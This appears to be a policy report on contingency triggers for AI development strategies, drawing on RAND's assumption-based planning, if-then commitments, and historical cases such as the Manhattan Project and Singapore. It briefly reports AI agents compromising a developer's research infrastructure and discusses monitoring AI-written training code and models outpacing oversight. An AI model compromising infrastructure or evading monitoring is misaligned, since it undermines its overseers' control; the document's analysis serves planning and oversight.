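# Contingency triggers for AI development strategies built on untested assumptions

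## What a contingency trigger is and what AI strategies assume

To set a contingency trigger, people write down an assumption their plan depends on, choose an observation that would show it failing, and decide in advance what they will do in that case. Triggers suit plans that have to start under uncertainty and then run for years, such as plans for developing advanced AI. These plans rest on beliefs about how fast capabilities will grow, whether safeguards will be ready in time, and what rival developers will do.

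Dewar explained the idea in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a handbook for planners, using the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes warm, dry weather, which the host can't control but can check in a weather report. If the report that morning predicts rain for the evening, the host moves the table indoors or picks another day.

### The parts of a trigger

An *assumption* is an unverified statement about the world that must be true for a plan to work. An *indicator*, which planners also call a signpost, is something people watch to tell whether the assumption still holds. A *threshold* is the value of the indicator at which a decision is due. A *trigger* links an indicator, a threshold and an action in advance, with someone responsible for each. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption slightly more broadly, as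 an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans, even if it is nearly certain.

In a hypothetical AI example, a developer's AI agents write much of the code that trains its next model. Human engineers review it, and the arrangement is safe only if they notice when something is wrong with the code.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Human reviewers catch serious faults in the training code that AI agents write. |
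| Indicator | The share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers find in a monthly blind test. |
| Threshold | Below 90 percent in two tests running. |
| Action | The agents lose permission to change training code until the score recovers. |
| Person responsible | The head of internal audit runs the test and reports the score; the head of research infrastructure withdraws the permission. |
| Deadline | Seven days after the second low score. |

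The figures are made up, but each row has a purpose. Without a deadline, people can easily still be discussing a low score after the training run has ended. If no one is named, each manager can assume that another is dealing with it. The test would run just as well without the assumption row, but that row records why the test exists. If the company later replaces its human reviewers with a second AI system, only someone who knows that reason will see that the test now measures the wrong thing.

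The best-known idea in AI policy that resembles a contingency trigger is the *if-then commitment*, a promise by a developer or regulator that if an AI system reaches a stated capability, stated protections will be in place or work will stop. In an example from a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The primer suggests reading "substantial" as better than 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system)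 where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy or keep the model.

In this report's terms, the "if" in an if-then commitment is a threshold and the "then" is an action. Such commitments usually don't state their underlying assumptions that tests will reveal the capability before anyone misuses it and that the protections can be ready by then. The primer partly addresses this by recommending a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near instead of waiting until it is clearly present.

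### Two origins

This way of planning has two sources, the older one military and the newer one the AI industry. *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI* (Dewar, Isaacson and Leed) reports that RAND, an American research organisation, had been trying since 1987 to improve the US Army's long-range planning. The Army was looking thirty years ahead by extending current trends, a method that tends to yield one plausible future, and the collapse of the Soviet empire showed how little use such a forecast could be. RAND's alternative starts from the assumptions under an existing plan. *Assumption-based planning for Army 21* (Dewar and Levin, 1992) applied it to the Army, and a year later Dewar, Builder and colleagues turned it into a general method of five steps. In the AI industry, Anthropic (2026) dates its Responsible Scaling Policy, a *safety framework* (a developer's published policy on how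 it assesses and limits severe risks), to September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. RAND's method is better at making planners admit what they are relying on, but it leaves fairly open what they must do when a signpost appears. If-then commitments specify the response much more firmly but make explicit much less of what the plan takes for granted.

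### What AI strategies take for granted

Some assumptions concern capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post of September 6, 2026, sets out the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, partly because automated research "could help us solve alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The post presents the idea that AI will help make its successors safe as a hope. It warns that nobody can assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. The hope becomes an assumption as soon as somebody draws up a schedule or staffing plan that works only if the automated safety researcher is built and can do the job.

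OpenAI's timing assumption is that it will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. By its own measurements, the company has already reached the previous step, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. A follow-up post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that between March and October 2026 the estimated rate at which agents finished research tasks on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work; it was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 35 percent for launching them. These figures alone don't show whether the doubling on shorter tasks in seven months or the continued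 failure at most half-day tasks is the better guide to progress by 2028.

A date like this can be wrong in either direction. If the automated researcher arrives a year early, every safeguard scheduled for 2028 will be a year late. A team that put off difficult safety work because it expected automated help will lose three years if the researcher arrives three years late.

Another assumption is that less careful competitors will overtake a developer that pauses alone. The Carnegie primer acknowledges that rules binding only some developers could put the responsible ones at a disadvantage in a global race. It suggests that early voluntary commitments include an *escape clause*, which releases a developer from a commitment if competitors do not keep a comparable one. Of the three assumptions, this is the one developers can cite as a reason not to act when another trigger fires. Whether it is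 true is much debated.

The three beliefs also depend on each other. A developer that believes its rivals are close behind will give itself less time, so it will rely more on AI systems to do the safety research that its own staff won't finish. If one of these beliefs turns out to be wrong, the developer may need to reexamine the others.

### Why nobody can simply test them first

Fully testing these assumptions often means going through the event that people are worried about. People will learn whether AI can make its successors safe when AI systems have done the safety work on a successor powerful enough for failure to matter. Good results on weaker models are encouraging, but they come from systems that people can still monitor fairly well. The only conclusive way to test a predicted date is to wait for it. To find out whether rivals would overtake it during a pause, a company has to pause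 and so take that risk.

The difficulty is clearest with weapons advice. The ideal experiment in the Carnegie primer would give one group of determined novices an AI model, give a control group the same resources without the model, and see which of them managed to produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it, for instance with a pathogen that doesn't spread among humans but poses similar laboratory problems. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of this general kind and reports that the results remain ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

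A company that expects a dangerous capability in a few years must hire people and build secure storage now, before it knows whether it is right. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study of predictions about human-level AI, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that governments may have to make consequential decisions before the uncertainty is resolved.

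Testing is still useful, because most indicators come from the partial tests that are possible, such as planted faults, laboratory proxies and success rates on research tasks. These tests can't settle whether the assumption holds, but they can show that it is becoming less plausible, which is enough for a trigger.

### Forecasts, targets and promises to stay flexible

People often offer one of three other things where a trigger would be needed, and each of them is useful for something else.

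A forecast gives a date or a probability, with no action attached. It may also change faster than any plan built on it. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the same question had produced one year before. A trigger can work even if the forecast date is wrong, as long as somebody notices when the event begins. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessment and give two examples: AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Either event, they argue, should lead planners to revise any assumption that advanced AI is a long way off. These examples are sensible but incomplete, because planners would still have to decide who does the revising and by when. OpenAI's 46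 percent is close to the second trigger's threshold, but it is a success rate on one class of task, not the share of AI research that machines carry out.

A target is something an organisation is trying to reach. March 2028 is a target for OpenAI's research staff, and if they meet it early they have done well. For the people responsible for safeguards, meeting it early would mean that a timing assumption had failed, and the target doesn't specify what they should do in that case.

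The promise to stay flexible is harder to judge, because it sometimes works. OpenAI promises in its September post to respond appropriately to any unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping development. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down part of its training system for a time and paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. But the promise doesn't specify the level of risk at which the company will act, so nobody outside could have said beforehand what would set off a pause or how long it would last, and nobody would have had grounds to complain if OpenAI hadn't paused. OpenAI came closer to a trigger on August 7, when preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities and Astra had to move to more secure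 research environments. The company's published Preparedness Framework already named that level.

A proposal from later in the year contains only some parts of a trigger. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "common limits" that all leading developers would agree not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. The main indicator would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, where lower is better. Developers would hold at the limit. The underlying assumption is Pachocki's expectation that AI could speed up its own development from 2027 and outpace the tools for monitoring it. Pachocki gave neither the first limit nor a starting date, according to Mint's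 *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard*. He offered a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning as an example of the milestone. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says the proposal doesn't specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Davidmanheim also objects to the indicator because Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per piece, so a naive comparison would put them closer to any fixed limit than they really are.

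### The main dispute

People who accept everything above still disagree about whether triggers are the right instrument for AI. Supporters see them as a way to prepare for severe risks without slowing the technology needlessly. The Carnegie primer adds the political argument that a trigger lets people act together without first agreeing on how near the danger is. People who expect a dangerous capability soon can expect the protections soon, while those who think it will never come can expect little burden beyond the testing.

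The opposing view is that a trigger also works as a permission. Until it fires, development goes on, and the existence of a threshold somewhere ahead makes going on look responsible. If the danger may already be close, or if no test can show that it isn't, then the time to stop is now and the threshold is a way of putting it off. The primer concedes a good deal of this. It accepts that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that for people who think the risks huge and imminent the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough. Sarma and colleagues concede something similar about timing: if the forecasters who expect human-level AI within one to four years are right, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend. They take this as an argument for urgency. Someone who favours stopping could take it as an argument for stopping. (There is a complaint from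 the opposite side too, that nobody can weigh the costs and benefits of an innovation in advance, in which case a threshold may well halt something harmless.)

Much of the disagreement depends on *warning time*, the time between a trigger firing and the moment its action must be complete. Waiting for a sign of trouble adds little risk if the first readable sign comes a year before the harm and the protections take six months to build. If the sign and the harm arrive together, even a carefully written trigger offers no protection. The rest of the disagreement depends on whether the developer will do what it promised once the sign appears. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework around commitments it thought it could realistically keep alone. One side can cite this as evidence that developers can improve a framework through experience, and the other as evidence that they abandon promised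 actions that become too burdensome.

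## Four historical plans that outlived their assumptions

No AI strategy has yet run its full course, so evidence on what people do when a plan's assumption fails has to come from older plans. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, began with a belief about a competitor. Between the world wars, British defence planners assumed that any great war was at least ten years off and that a fleet could reach Singapore soon enough to save it. After 2011, Britain's pandemic planners relied on a belief about which kind of disease would come. In each case, people inside government had evidence against the belief well before the outcome, but the plan continued for months or years with little change.

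### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium in 1938, Germany still had physicists of Werner Heisenberg's rank, and many scientists believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. In Britain the following March, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argued that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb and that the best reply was to threaten retaliation with another. All four were émigrés from continental Europe, and they wanted the weapon as a deterrent. During the war, the Allies damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for one kind of nuclear reactor. The Germans quickly rebuilt it, according to HistoryNet,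 which seemed to confirm the danger.

The Americans assumed that Germany was building a bomb and might finish first. This assumption had the most influence in the summer of 1942, when they moved from research to production. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. He warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence about German work and was reasoning from what his own side knew. His conclusion also helped his case for more resources. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding not to give a bomb priority, because it would take an immense effort they could hardly spare and because they thought nobody else was likely to succeed.

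British intelligence was the first to see that the assumption was failing. It had a source inside German scientific publishing, and by the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Its officers could easily account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the industrial plants a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely but couldn't accept this as a final conclusion. He first wanted an explanation for the repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and for its scientists' early interest.

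In effect, Groves would give up the assumption only when no doubt remained, which was impossible without occupying Germany. He had a good argument for caution, since giving up the assumption wrongly might let Hitler get the bomb, while keeping it wrongly would mean spending a great deal on a deterrent the United States didn't need. But the same argument would have justified almost any amount of effort for as long as the war lasted.

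Much better evidence came in November 1944. Alsos, an Allied mission of scientists and intelligence officers, was following the advancing armies in search of German nuclear research. In Strasbourg it reached a university where the Nazis had installed several leading scientists. The captured scientists wouldn't talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large collection of their papers and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes a statement he made years later, in which he called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" and noted that he had them eight months before the first American test. In 1944 he was less certain and wanted further investigation to confirm the finding.

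Historians disagree about when Groves accepted it. Some think he had doubts until the Allies seized the German materials and scientists in the spring of 1945. His biographer, Stan Norris, puts the change at the end of November or the start of December 1944, in a comment on the historian Wellerstein's (2012) post *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit who heard the news so that the scientists would keep working. If Norris is right, Groves was the person best placed to act on the failed assumption but had a reason to keep the failure quiet.

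One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did act. He was a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed and built, and he had begun to doubt the German threat without any information from spies. In an interview with the National Security Archive, he recalled seeing soon after he arrived in early 1944 how enormous an effort the bomb required of the Americans, even with their resources intact. He reasoned that Germany could hardly manage the same while losing a war, but he stayed because the Germans might still have found a shortcut. In November, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the head of the British team told him that the Germans weren't working on a bomb, and he immediately asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

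The story became public only in 1985, when Rotblat published an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *Rotblat Account*, the extract that the Nuclear Museum reprints, gives his explanation of why colleagues who had also joined because of Germany didn't leave too. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

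Rotblat's departure is the best-known example of someone acting because the assumption had failed, but it may not have been purely a matter of conscience. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, believes he was partly pushed out. Groves was uneasy about foreign scientists taking secrets home, the British wanted to simplify their delegation, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. Rotblat also warned that he had left personal matters out of his account.

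By the time he left, the project had other purposes. In May 1943 the small committee that oversaw it had discussed where to use the first bomb. According to the minutes, signed by Groves, the general view favoured a Japanese fleet at Truk, a Pacific harbour, partly because the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. The next month Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind. In February 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was telling some of the same men that it *had been* in a serious race with Germany.

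Rotblat recalled that Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat gave this account four decades later and didn't vouch for the exact words. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible, if a little too perfect.

Few of the scientists knew that the target had changed. Makhijani interviewed several of them and found that they did not know the committee had discussed Germany as a first target in 1943 and apparently rejected it. They recalled no discussion of targets among themselves until well into 1945. When Rotblat decided to leave the project, security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test followed in July, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

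The project's leaders could have written a trigger in 1942, when they committed to production. Under it, British and American intelligence would report every three months on whether Germany had plants for separating uranium or making plutonium. If they found none for two reports in a row, Roosevelt and Churchill would have sixty days to decide in writing whether the project should continue and for what purpose, and would then inform the heads of its laboratories.

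Based on the British evidence, this trigger would have fired in the spring of 1944. It very probably wouldn't have stopped the bomb, because the war with Japan was still going on and the project's leaders already had Japan in mind. But they would have had to decide on the new purpose openly, at least among themselves, while people who had joined to deter Hitler could still object. Because the trigger only required a decision, firing too early would have done little harm, which addresses most of Groves's worry about uncertain intelligence.

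### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British government told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that the Empire would not fight a great war in the next ten years. This was a reasonable guess, with Germany beaten and the Treasury short of money. The Prime Minister later told the Commons that the instruction also called for provision to expand trained units in an emergency (Hansard, 1924).

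An assumption made in 1919 about the next ten years would have expired in 1929. Winston Churchill, who had proposed the rule as war secretary, changed this in 1928, when he was Chancellor of the Exchequer and wanted tighter control over military spending. *The Basis of Service Estimates*, the Cabinet minute, sets out the new wording: the forces should assume "that at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". The ten years now restarted every day, so the rule had no end date and stayed in force until somebody persuaded the Cabinet to cancel it.

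The minute also recommended reviewing the assumption, so its supporters recognized that it might fail. But they didn't state what evidence would count against it or what the government would do if that evidence appeared. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised on military policy, adopted the rule despite a warning from Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister. He told the committee that nobody could say at any moment that war was impossible for the next ten years, and that it would be most dangerous to be nine and a half years away from being prepared.

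In 1931 Ramsay MacDonald, then Prime Minister, wanted to abolish the rule because of the international situation, but his Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, persuaded the government to keep it. That April Sir Frederick Field, the head of the navy, reported that the fleet could no longer protect British trade efficiently in a war and that no port in the Empire had adequate defences. Japan attacked Manchuria in September and Shanghai early in 1932. The Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three services, protested again, and on March 23 the Cabinet dropped the rule.

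Very little happened next. In the same decision, the Cabinet warned the forces that the change did not justify spending more without regard to the financial crisis. The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* describes how the Chiefs of Staff reported serious deficiencies in every part of the forces and how the Committee of Imperial Defence recommended a programme to deal with the worst of them. The official *History of the Second World War* dates the first such programme to 1933 and 1934. As late as autumn 1937, the minister for the coordination of defence was reminding the Chiefs of Staff that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade. RUSI's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* describes his cost review at the time, in which each service chief argued for his own service and in effect bid against the others.

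So the government had a way to drop the assumption but hadn't decided what to do once it did. A trigger written in 1928 could have settled that. If any great power used force to seize territory, the Chiefs of Staff would have three months to submit a costed list of what the forces lacked, and the Treasury would have to fund the items that took longest to build, such as shipyards and aircraft factories. The trigger would have fired in September 1931, only six months before the Cabinet dropped the rule but about two years before the first programme. A government in the middle of the Depression might well have refused to pay, but it would at least have had the list, and it could have put the slowest items ahead of equipment that factories could produce quickly.

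### Singapore

Britain couldn't afford to keep a large fleet in both Europe and Asia. From 1921 it planned to build a naval base at Singapore and send ships there if Japan attacked. A garrison only had to hold the base until the fleet arrived. Planners called this interval the "period before relief" and used it to work out how many troops the garrison needed and how much food and ammunition to store.

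The despatch of Lieutenant-General Arthur Percival, who commanded in Malaya when Singapore fell, sets out the assumptions in force in 1937 (The London Gazette, 1948). The fleet would sail from home waters as soon as war with Japan broke out and arrive within 70 days, ending any danger of losing Singapore. The defenders therefore had to prepare only for attacks that Japan could finish in that time. A later review by General Henry Pownall, reproduced in FEPOW Family's *Pownall Report*, gives the wait as three months and adds the assumption that any threat would come by sea. Both sets of assumptions depended on the fleet being free to leave, whatever was happening in Europe.

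The estimate then grew.

| Date | Planned wait for the fleet |
|---|---|
| First estimate | 42 days |
| 1937 | 70 days |
| June 1939 | 90 days, plus 15 for taking on supplies |
| September 1939 | 180 days |
| August 1940 | The Chiefs of Staff accept that they can't send the fleet |

People had been pointing out the weakness for years. In 1926 Henry Wynter, an Australian officer, argued in a lecture that war in the Pacific was most likely to come while Britain was busy with a crisis in Europe, and that Singapore was vulnerable from the land and the air. He kept up his criticism and ended up in a junior post. In November 1937 Percival, then a staff officer in Malaya, planned an attack on Singapore from the Japanese point of view. He concluded that the fleet was unlikely to arrive in 70 days because of the situation in Europe, so the Japanese could take their time and come through southern Thailand.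 His paper went to the War Office in London. His commander, William Dobbie, wrote the following May that he regarded an attack from the north as the greatest danger to the fortress and that infantry could get through most of the jungle.

A change from 70 to 180 days should have led to a different plan. An enemy with six months can land further away, build airfields and bring up more troops, so the defenders need a larger army and air force as well as more food. According to the London Gazette, the official consequences of the change in 1939 were permission to build up six months of reserves and the dispatch of one Indian brigade, which the army had been holding ready. The Chiefs of Staff had not formally lengthened the period. They had decided only to stock Singapore for six months, because changing the period would have meant reconsidering the size of the garrison in all three services,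 and they thought the data too uncertain to justify a detailed review.

In April 1940 Lionel Bond, the next commander in Malaya, estimated that he needed about 40 infantry battalions, or 25 if the air force could guarantee to stop the Japanese from keeping a base within range. That August the Chiefs of Staff formally recognised that both assumptions of 1937 no longer held. France had fallen, so the fleet had to stay in European waters, and Japan's advance southward, new airfields in Thailand and longer-range aircraft had made an attack by land far more likely. The Chiefs set a new target of 336 front-line aircraft, to be in place by the end of 1941.

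When Japan attacked on December 8, 1941, Malaya and Singapore had 164 front-line aircraft, 31 of the 48 battalions planned for that date, and no tanks. Japanese aircraft sank the two large warships Britain had sent. Singapore, whose stores were still planned for a 180-day wait, surrendered on February 15, 1942, 69 days after the first landings.

Of the plans here, this one came closest to having a trigger. The planners had an indicator, which they revised regularly, but no threshold or required action. The 1937 plan could have added both by stating that if the expected wait rose above 70 days, the Chiefs of Staff would have three months either to enlarge the garrison and air force for the longer wait or to tell the Cabinet, Australia and New Zealand in writing that Britain might not be able to hold the base.

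That trigger would have fired in June 1939, thirty months before the attack. It might not have saved Singapore. In 1941 Britain sent 676 aircraft and 446 tanks to the Soviet Union, which suggests that its leaders had weapons they could have sent to Singapore but chose, perhaps rightly, to use them elsewhere. The trigger would have made more difference to Australia. In November 1939, Britain assured Australia that Singapore would not fall, while Australia was considering sending troops to Europe or the Middle East. Australia sent troops overseas and lost almost a quarter of them at Singapore. Honest notice in 1939 would have let its government make that decision with better information, even if Britain had no more aircraft to send.

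### The wrong kind of pandemic

Britain's health departments published an influenza pandemic strategy in 2011, and it was still the country's only pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived. The departments expected a new influenza virus, which was reasonable because influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. They also believed planners could adapt the same arrangements to another disease, such as SARS, a coronavirus that had spread from China in 2002 and 2003. This assumption was riskier because the best response to a virus depends on how it spreads.

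Influenza often passes from one person to the next within two or three days, too fast for health workers to trace and isolate many contacts. The strategy therefore treated trying to halt a new influenza virus as a waste of public health resources. Britain stockpiled antiviral drugs, arranged to buy vaccine and prepared for very large numbers of sick and dead. Doctors had neither a vaccine nor a proven drug for SARS, but most patients became infectious only after they fell ill, so health authorities were able to end the outbreak by finding and isolating them. People could pass on Covid-19 before they had symptoms, which made it harder to contain than SARS, but it spread slowly enough for large-scale testing and tracing to help.

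SARS was the first warning, eight years before the strategy appeared. MERS, another coronavirus, followed in 2012, and in 2015 a single traveller started an outbreak of 186 cases in South Korea. In response, health officials in England rehearsed a MERS outbreak in February 2016, in an exercise called Alice. In their report, they asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-monitoring for people who had been exposed. But the government's public risk register for 2017 still treated influenza and new infectious diseases as separate dangers, allowing for as many as 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and no more than 100 from an emerging disease.

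The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, in July 2024. It found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that its strategy was out of date, hard to adapt and virtually abandoned by the government as soon as the virus arrived. It particularly criticised the lack of a testing, tracing and isolation system that could expand quickly. It also found that ministers had not challenged their advisers enough and that advisers had too little freedom to disagree, which left groupthink uncorrected. Officials had also left many recommendations from a large 2016 influenza exercise unfinished, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

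A trigger in the 2011 strategy could have made South Korea's experience harder to ignore. It could have given the health department twelve months to produce a costed plan for large-scale testing, tracing and isolation if a respiratory virus other than influenza caused more than 100 cases in one outbreak in a country with modern hospitals. South Korea's MERS outbreak passed 100 cases in June 2015, four and a half years before Covid-19 reached Britain. The plan would have addressed the gap that the Inquiry considered so damaging, though it wouldn't have told ministers when to close schools or how to weigh the economic damage. The fate of the 2016 recommendations suggests that it might never have been carried out.

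AI safety frameworks are open to the same mistake. Developers test for specific dangers, such as weapons advice and hacking, and prepare protections to match. If the first severe harm comes from a danger they didn't test for, good scores on those tests won't help much, and the protections may not be adaptable.

### Hindsight and other explanations

Famous failures like these can't show how often an outdated assumption leads to disaster. People study Singapore because it fell, but they rarely study a plan whose assumption failed harmlessly, or one whose owners reacted to a warning that turned out to be wrong. Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Wynter's lecture is easy to pick out now, but officials in the 1920s had to read it alongside many other predictions, most of which nobody remembers.

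These cases include some false alarms. The ten-year assumption was true every day from August 1919 until September 1929, so a government that abandoned it in 1922 would have bought ships and aircraft that were old by the time war came. Admiral Jellicoe warned Australia in 1919 that British and Japanese interests would inevitably clash, and they did, 22 years later. Compton's 1942 warning was wrong about Germany and helped speed up the development of the atomic bomb. An international index published in October 2019 ranked Britain second in the world for pandemic preparedness, and it wasn't foolish to trust that ranking.

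The best reply is to set the outcomes aside and look only at what officials had in writing beforehand.

| Plan | Evidence in official hands | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Strasbourg papers, November 1944 | First atomic test, July 1945 | 8 months |
| Ten Year Rule | Cabinet drops the rule, March 1932 | War with Germany, September 1939 | About 7½ years |
| Singapore | Chiefs of Staff accept that both assumptions have failed, August 1940 | Japanese attack, December 1941 | 16 months |
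| Influenza strategy | Exercise on a MERS outbreak, February 2016 | First British Covid-19 cases, January 2020 | Nearly 4 years |

This reply is strongest for Singapore, where the officials responsible for the plan accepted more than a year before the attack that its assumptions had failed, so nobody needs hindsight to pick out the right warning. The Cabinet's decision of 1932 is nearly as clear. Strasbourg is good evidence too, though Goudsmit wanted confirmation. The reply is weakest for influenza, because officials had rehearsed a different disease without concluding that their main strategy was wrong, and respected outsiders thought they were doing well. A trigger might have helped most in this case, since it would have required a second plan without anyone having to win an argument about the first. But somebody in 2011 would have had to choose the right indicator, which is much easier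 to do now.

It is unclear whether the outdated assumptions caused the trouble at all. For the Ten Year Rule, the alternative explanation is pressure to cut spending. *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule* (Bell, 2010) claims that the rule had very little effect, and the budget figures give this view some support. British defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million in 1921–22 and £102 million in 1932. Nearly nine tenths of that fall came in the first two years, when any government would have been demobilising a wartime army. Rearmament was also slow to start after the rule ended in 1932. Other historians see the rule, at least from 1925, as a tool by which the Treasury controlled the services. If they are right, the rule mattered as an argument for decisions the Treasury wanted to make anyway, and without it the Treasury would probably have found another argument.

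The other explanations for why the Manhattan Project continued are momentum and new aims. By late 1944 the factories existed and the scientists wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Earlier technical choices had also begun to shape policy. The idea of using the bomb on cities seems to have started at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944, largely because of problems with delivering and detonating it. Meanwhile, the people in charge had come to see Japan, rather than Germany, as the enemy. On this account, the project outlived its assumption because its aims no longer depended on it, and calling that a planning failure would be a mistake, since its leaders got what they wanted. The people who had a complaint were the scientists who had agreed to build a deterrent and were now building a weapon for use against a country without an atomic bomb.

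These explanations limit what a trigger could have done. It couldn't have paid for aircraft in the Depression or made Groves want to stop. But it could have brought decisions forward, and Singapore's defenders lacked time above all. Sixteen months was too short to meet the target for aircraft, but the thirty months from June 1939 might have been enough if Britain had given Malaya priority. People who relied on a plan, such as the Australian government or the physicists at Los Alamos, could also have learned from a trigger that their reason for accepting the plan no longer held.

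An AI developer that says it must move fast because a rival is close behind is in a position similar to the Manhattan Project's in 1942. It will probably find its rival hard to observe, as Groves did, but it can decide now what it would do if it learned that the rival was two years behind. If it would carry on at the same speed, then the rival isn't the reason for the speed, and watching the rival won't help anyone judge when the developer should slow down.

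## Finding the assumptions that carry a plan

The planners of Singapore had written down how long the fleet would take to arrive, so they could at least watch the number grow. Most planners write down much less, and nobody can attach a trigger to an assumption that nobody has noticed. RAND's method, Assumption-Based Planning, is largely a way of noticing. Its five steps are:

1. Identify the assumptions under the plan.
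2. Pick out the *load-bearing* ones, whose failure would force a significant change in the plan, and the *vulnerable* ones, which plausible events could make false within its lifetime.
3. Define signposts, or indicators, for those assumptions.
4. Define *shaping actions*, which make an assumption more likely to stay true.
5. Define *hedging actions*, which prepare the plan's owner in case it fails.

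This is the order in Dewar's 2002 book. In the 1993 report, planners identify the load-bearing assumptions, which it calls "important", as part of the first step. In both versions, planners can take the last three steps in any order after finishing the first two.

### Uncovering what nobody wrote down

Some assumptions are easy to find because a headquarters ordered its planners to make them, such as the assumption that NATO will still exist in fifteen years. Planners choose and state others themselves. Dewar and colleagues divide the unstated ones into those that planners haven't recognised and those that they know about but would rather not mention. They found both kinds in a plan for the US Army. Its drafters hadn't noticed that they were counting on having long-range weapons at least as good as any enemy's. They also assumed, without mentioning it, that the country would still have a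 separate Army in fifteen years.

One way to find such assumptions is to search a plan for the words "will" and "must". According to Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), an unsigned summary of Dewar's book, a planner who writes that competition will be brutal has stopped considering other possibilities. "Must" marks what planners think they have no choice about. The summary treats every "will" as a load-bearing assumption, which goes too far, since people also use the word for intentions and trivial certainties.

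Looking for choices, as the 1993 report does, is a better filter. If an army's planners write that they will stress attack over defence, they probably believe something about future wars that favours attacking, and a reader can ask them what it is. A reader learns very little from a promise to train the best soldiers, because any army would promise that.

Planners can also start from the actions in a plan and ask what belief justifies each one. A company normally builds a factory because it expects demand to rise. If nobody there expects that, it is worth looking for another reason, because people rarely spend large sums without one. Perhaps the directors think spare capacity will deter competitors but never wrote that down.

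Dewar adds two sources of assumptions that people overlook. First, the plan itself may have created new ones. A company that sets up an unusual production line to compete with a cheaper rival may stretch its finances so far that it now needs interest rates to stay stable for three years. Second, when a plan has worked for a long time, its original assumptions can become habits that nobody questions because everyone shares them. He suggests showing outsiders the list of load-bearing assumptions with a note that these are all the planners could think of, which encourages the outsiders to add something obvious.

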